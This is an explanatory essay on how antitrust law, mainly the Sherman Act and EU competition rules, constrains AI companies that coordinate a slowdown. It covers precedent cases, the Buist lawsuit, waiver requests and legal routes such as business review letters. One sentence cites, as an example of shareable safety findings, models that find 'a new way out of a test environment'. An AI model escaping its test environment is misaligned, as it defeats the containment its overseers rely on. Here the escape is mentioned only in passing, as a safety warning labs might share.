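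Such a deferral would need to be enforced before companies stopped complying voluntarily. The US government couldn't rely on research grants to do this, but every frontier developer needs advanced chips. If the government made access to large numbers of chips conditional on following the rules, it would have roughly as much power over AI companies as NIH had over biologists, and companies couldn't avoid the rules by using private funding.

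## Antitrust law: how far it stands in the way

AI companies sell competing products, and their customers can sue them for agreeing to improve those products more slowly, as four customers did in September 2026. Nobody accused the biologists who deferred their experiments in 1974 of restraining trade, because they were mostly academics with nothing to sell.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US federal antitrust law, bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a café that promises to buy all its bread from one baker can't buy any from another. Courts therefore read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

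Companies can agree without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight by name, asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each could see that the plan would work only if the others joined, and they largely went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement, without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another.

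A firm may lawfully watch a rival and do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They could show that the companies had stayed out, and that one chief executive had told a newspaper that invading a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Court found this insufficient because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs must allege facts at the outset that make an agreement plausible, not just possible.

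Once there is an agreement, a court usually applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, which usually covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, the court holds the agreement unlawful without considering whether the companies had good motives or achieved good results. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies may then show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could make alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

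Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that judges sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a restriction of output, either because they have little experience of the arrangement or because the product couldn't exist without it. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on rules before they can sell tickets to a match.

The penalties are heavy. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals, though it generally reserves them for blatant cartels. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. If an agreement delayed a better chatbot by six months, and a court valued the missing improvement at $1 a month for each of 50 million subscribers, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the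 companies in the agreement.

### Why danger is not a defence

The precedent that matters most for a pause is a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that people would die in badly designed buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true.

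Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". In his view, Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so anyone who disagreed had to persuade Congress. He also rejected an exception for dangerous goods, reasoning that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the Act.

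Amodei's case for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument. They argued that competing on price makes buildings unsafe, and he argues that competing on speed makes AI unsafe. Extinction is a worse risk than collapsing buildings, but Stevens's reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the danger. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Court again refused to relax the Act for restraints that serve important social aims.

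AI companies would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. Customers might buy more AI if they trusted it, and a shared method of containing models might let companies sell products that none of them would dare to release now. Stevens left room for such arguments, since he accepted that some professional rules promote competition. These arguments suit a common safety test much better than a speed limit, because a speed limit makes AI safer only by reducing competition, and Stevens didn't let the engineers defend their agreement that way.

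### Carmakers that agreed to hold back technology

Competition authorities have twice pursued companies for slowing technical progress together, both times in the car industry. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over devices that reduce smog. The companies had pooled their patents and, according to the complaint, agreed that none would install a device before the others. The government claimed that one device, which captured fumes from the engine's crankcase, could have gone into 1962 models nationwide, but that the companies agreed to wait for the 1963 models even though some had been willing to install it earlier.

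The carmakers settled the civil case that autumn without admitting anything. They paid no fine, but they promised not to agree with each other to hold back such devices, and to license their existing patents without royalties.

In the European case, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car that carries more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel.

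This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. The Commission also told the carmakers that they had been free to standardise the opening for refilling AdBlue, discuss the fluid's quality, and develop dosing software together.

In both cases the companies held back technology that would have made their products cleaner. A pause would hold back the dangerous product itself, which might benefit the public, and neither case shows how a judge would treat such an agreement. But both show that authorities will treat an agreement to slow technical progress as a restraint of trade even when it doesn't cover prices. They also show how AI companies that agree on a minimum safeguard could easily go on to agree that nobody will exceed it.

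### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement? | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No | None | Lawful |
| Companies share safety findings | Usually | Rule of reason | Lawful if they leave out commercial plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety test | Yes | Rule of reason | Lawful if it is open and each company decides how to respond |
| Companies cap their rate of progress | Yes | Per se rule, or rule of reason with a weak defence | Probably unlawful without help from government |

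Felstead finds little antitrust concern in a pause that a company decides on independently. Without an agreement between companies, there is no conspiracy, however much the pause harms customers. On this reasoning, OpenAI's halts in training and Anthropic's six-week delay were lawful, provided that each company decided for itself. A company may even pause in the hope that its rivals will follow.

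An AI firm has to be careful about publicly offering to stop if its rivals do. Such an offer invites an agreement, and the FTC can treat the invitation as unfair competition even if nobody accepts. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a public call with investors to signal to its main rival how both could end a price war.

OpenAI's charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but can hardly assist another project without that project's consent. Once the two had a deal, OpenAI's unilateral restraint would become part of an agreement, which a court might see as an agreement to restrict output. The question may never arise, because the charter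 doesn't define such a project or say exactly when the promise applies.

Sharing safety findings mostly carries little antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, but only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it could also let a company work out what its rival was about to launch. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates, product strategies or pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. Companies can leave those details out of a safety warning, such as one that models have found a new way out of a test environment. They can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

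A common safety test carries more antitrust risk if the companies that write it can use it to exclude competitors. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The steel-pipe makers said they were worried about toxic fumes, but a jury found the leading steel company liable, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give it antitrust immunity. If four large AI companies wrote a test that start-ups couldn't afford, they would attract the same suspicion. Their risk would be lower if outsiders helped write the test and each company remained free to decide what to do after failing it.

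A joint cap on progress takes that freedom away. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several versions of a scheme in which failed tests for dangerous capabilities trigger a stop. In one, the companies sign a contract with one another, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would hold it illegal under the per se rule. In another, each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. One company's failed test would still reduce another's output, and separate contracts might not protect the companies, just as separate letters did not protect the film distributors. But Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a plausible argument for the rule of reason. Even under that rule, the decision about the engineers would be an obstacle.

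Embedded evaluators can work at several companies without creating an antitrust problem, but they would create one if a finding at OpenAI obliged Anthropic to stop, or if they passed one company's commercial plans to another.

### The request for a waiver

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He said the government could mediate between the companies or let them talk by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

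A waiver for conversations would not be enough for his own plan, because the plan's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, and companies allowed to discuss a limit would still need permission to agree on one. AI companies seem to have asked for more in private. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

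Altman's view that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption is right for embedded evaluators and most shared safety work, but it would be bad legal advice for a joint cap.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded three days after Amodei's essay. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he didn't name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving his personal opinion. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with one another.

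This suspicion is a sensible default, and it follows the same logic as the theory of raising rivals' costs. But a legal limit on pace and an antitrust exemption can also be substitutes. If Congress passed the limit that Amodei wants, the companies would slow down to comply with the law and would no longer need an exemption. A company that wanted a cartel would prefer the exemption, because it could then choose the terms.

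Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson had already called competition among language model developers healthy in August, citing the almost weekly release of new models. A slowdown would probably make those releases less frequent, so by his measure the harm to competition would be easy to show.

The rest of the administration was no friendlier to the companies' request, dismissing it as "moat-digging". Investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a business from competitors. A change of president might not help much either. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, told a conference in 2024 that there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*.

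Congress came closer to granting a much smaller exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill to protect companies that share information about threats from AI. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law. It also wouldn't have permitted a joint slowdown, since companies can share information about a threat without agreeing to act on it.

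### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that includes xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They accused the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are from Florida and California.

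The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. They describe the companies' deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

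OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for the waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they intended to go ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs do not claim the companies are lying about the danger. This is good tactics, because sincere fear is no defence to a per se violation and, after the engineers' case, a weak defence under the rule of reason. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

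The public evidence for the alleged agreement looks weak. The statements set no speed, date or limit on training, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the deal. Musk's and Hassabis's replies were especially vague. The companies' later conduct doesn't look much like a joint plan either, since OpenAI and Anthropic held back at different times and for different reasons, and Google and xAI appear to have announced no slowdown. A prosecutor wouldn't necessarily need to show that the companies carried out their agreement, but customers seeking damages would have to show that it hurt them, which would mean proving how good Claude or ChatGPT would otherwise have been.

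The law also protects part of what the companies did. Under a doctrine that began with a dispute between railroads and truckers in 1961, rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm competition. Amodei's essay was partly a request to Washington. The doctrine protects companies that ask for a slowdown, but it would not protect a private agreement among them to slow down.

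Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence. If the three companies spent those weeks comparing containment methods, they probably did nothing wrong. If they discussed when each would train its next model, the case is much stronger. Only internal documents could establish which they discussed, and the plaintiffs will get those documents only if a judge finds their complaint plausible. No ruling appears to have come by early December, and the companies' obvious first move is to ask the court to dismiss the case.

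If a court dismissed the case, it would probably do so because there was no agreement. A dismissal on that ground would reassure executives who endorse one another's essays, but it would not settle whether they can legally sign a pact.

### Routes short of an exemption

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says companies already have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver. He says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

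The simplest way for a company to find out whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan is to describe it to the department and request a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. During the 2020 pandemic, it promised answers within a week on urgent health projects, and it took only days to clear a joint effort by medical distributors to supply protective equipment. As of November 2025, Felstead knew of no AI company that had asked. He suggests that companies may fear a refusal to answer, which would leave them more uncertain than before. Even a favourable letter states only what the department intends at present, and it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

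The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract to carry out a joint venture, and if the partners notify the government, anyone who wins a case against them collects only actual damages. In the chatbot example, that would reduce the damages from $900 million to $300 million. Companies could probably use the Act to design tests together or compare measurements of their models' reliability. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

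Under the same Act, courts must judge organisations that develop standards under the rule of reason. This protection does not cover the companies taking part, so members who manipulate a standard for their own benefit, as the steel-pipe makers did, can still be held liable.

Regulators could also publish general guidance. Until December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in which they promised to leave most small collaborations alone. This applied to partners that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. An agreement between all the leading AI companies would have met neither condition. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Anthropic asked for guidance on permissible safety coordination in 2024.

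A joint cap on progress would need more active help from the government. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It could probably cover a pause in AI training, but only if a president wanted one.

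A state can also shield companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result. California could try this for AI. The state would have to review the companies' agreed limits itself, since approving a private deal and leaving the companies to run it wouldn't count as supervision. The Trump administration, which already challenges state AI laws in court, would surely object.

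### Europe has no waiver to give

An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition within its market, wherever the companies sign them, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

Companies could once submit an agreement to the European Commission and receive an individual exemption. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the EU abolished that system in 2004, and the only soft safe harbour it has since created for standards among competitors covers sustainability. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for a general exception. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose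 no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place.

A shared safety test could meet these conditions. A cap that covered every leading developer would be hard to justify under the last condition, and also under the first, since the companies would have to argue that slower development counts as progress.

European judges have sometimes been more open than American ones to aims other than competition. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in 2023 the court limited this approach to rules whose object isn't to restrict competition. A cap on progress could easily be judged to have that object, as the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue was.

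Constantin says that nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance. The companies could ask, because the Commission gives informal guidance on new questions, though its guidance doesn't bind courts.

### A ruse, a reason for guidance or a case for exemption?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. They have a point about the talks, most of which are already lawful. But "ruse" is harder to defend as a description of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic asked for guidance two years before it proposed pacing, and it delayed its own training after the administration refused the waiver, when it could have used the refusal as an excuse to keep training.

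In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports that the antitrust specialists it asked mostly wanted guidance and that few favoured a special exemption. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought business review letters suited the problem well, but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. A respondent who opposed any exemption argued that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm, and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly.

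The respondent who examined the question most closely rejected the idea that agencies could simply weigh safety against competition. The respondent wrote that the Supreme Court's Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids this, and that agencies that accepted safety as a justification would soon be asked to accept other social goals too. The respondent still preferred agency guidance to legislation, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

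An agency can issue guidance promising not to sue, but it can't stop customers like the plaintiffs in Buist from suing. So guidance would work well for sharing and testing, where the companies would probably win in court anyway, but badly for a joint cap, where they would probably lose. Specialists who want guidance but no exemption are in effect choosing to leave a private cap illegal, which is defensible if the government will set a limit itself.

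Those who favour an antitrust exemption mostly want a narrow one. Felstead sees considerable merit in a Law Reform Institute draft that would let companies exchange information and assistance to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The government could still seek a court order against anything anticompetitive that resulted. The draft borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies that warn one another about hackers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), by Schnabel and Crane, supports legislation to protect collaboration on AI security risks. These exemptions would help companies a lot in sharing warnings but would do very little to help them coordinate a pause.

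### How much refusal the law can explain

The law gives companies a real reason not to agree on a joint cap. Their lawyers can point to the engineers, the carmakers and now the Buist complaint, and no official has offered them protection. Even if the companies expected to win, they would face years of litigation and have to disclose internal messages. The legal risk probably discourages some lawful cooperation too, because a cautious lawyer may advise an executive to skip a meeting about containment if the conversation could turn to release dates.

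But the companies were refusing restraints long before they blamed the law. None of the objections that Pichai, Altman and Hassabis made to the 2023 pause letter appears to have been mainly about antitrust. No company seems to have submitted a plan for a pause to the Justice Department either. A request would have cost little compared with a training run, and even a refusal would have shown that the law was the obstacle.

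Antitrust law also can't explain opposition to legislation. A company that stops because a statute requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, yet OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047.

The Sherman Act does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic could extend its delay from six weeks to six months without raising an issue under Section 1. It would lose ground to OpenAI and Google, but that is a commercial reason for refusing. The law becomes important only when Anthropic tries to avoid that loss by getting OpenAI and Google to promise that they will wait too.
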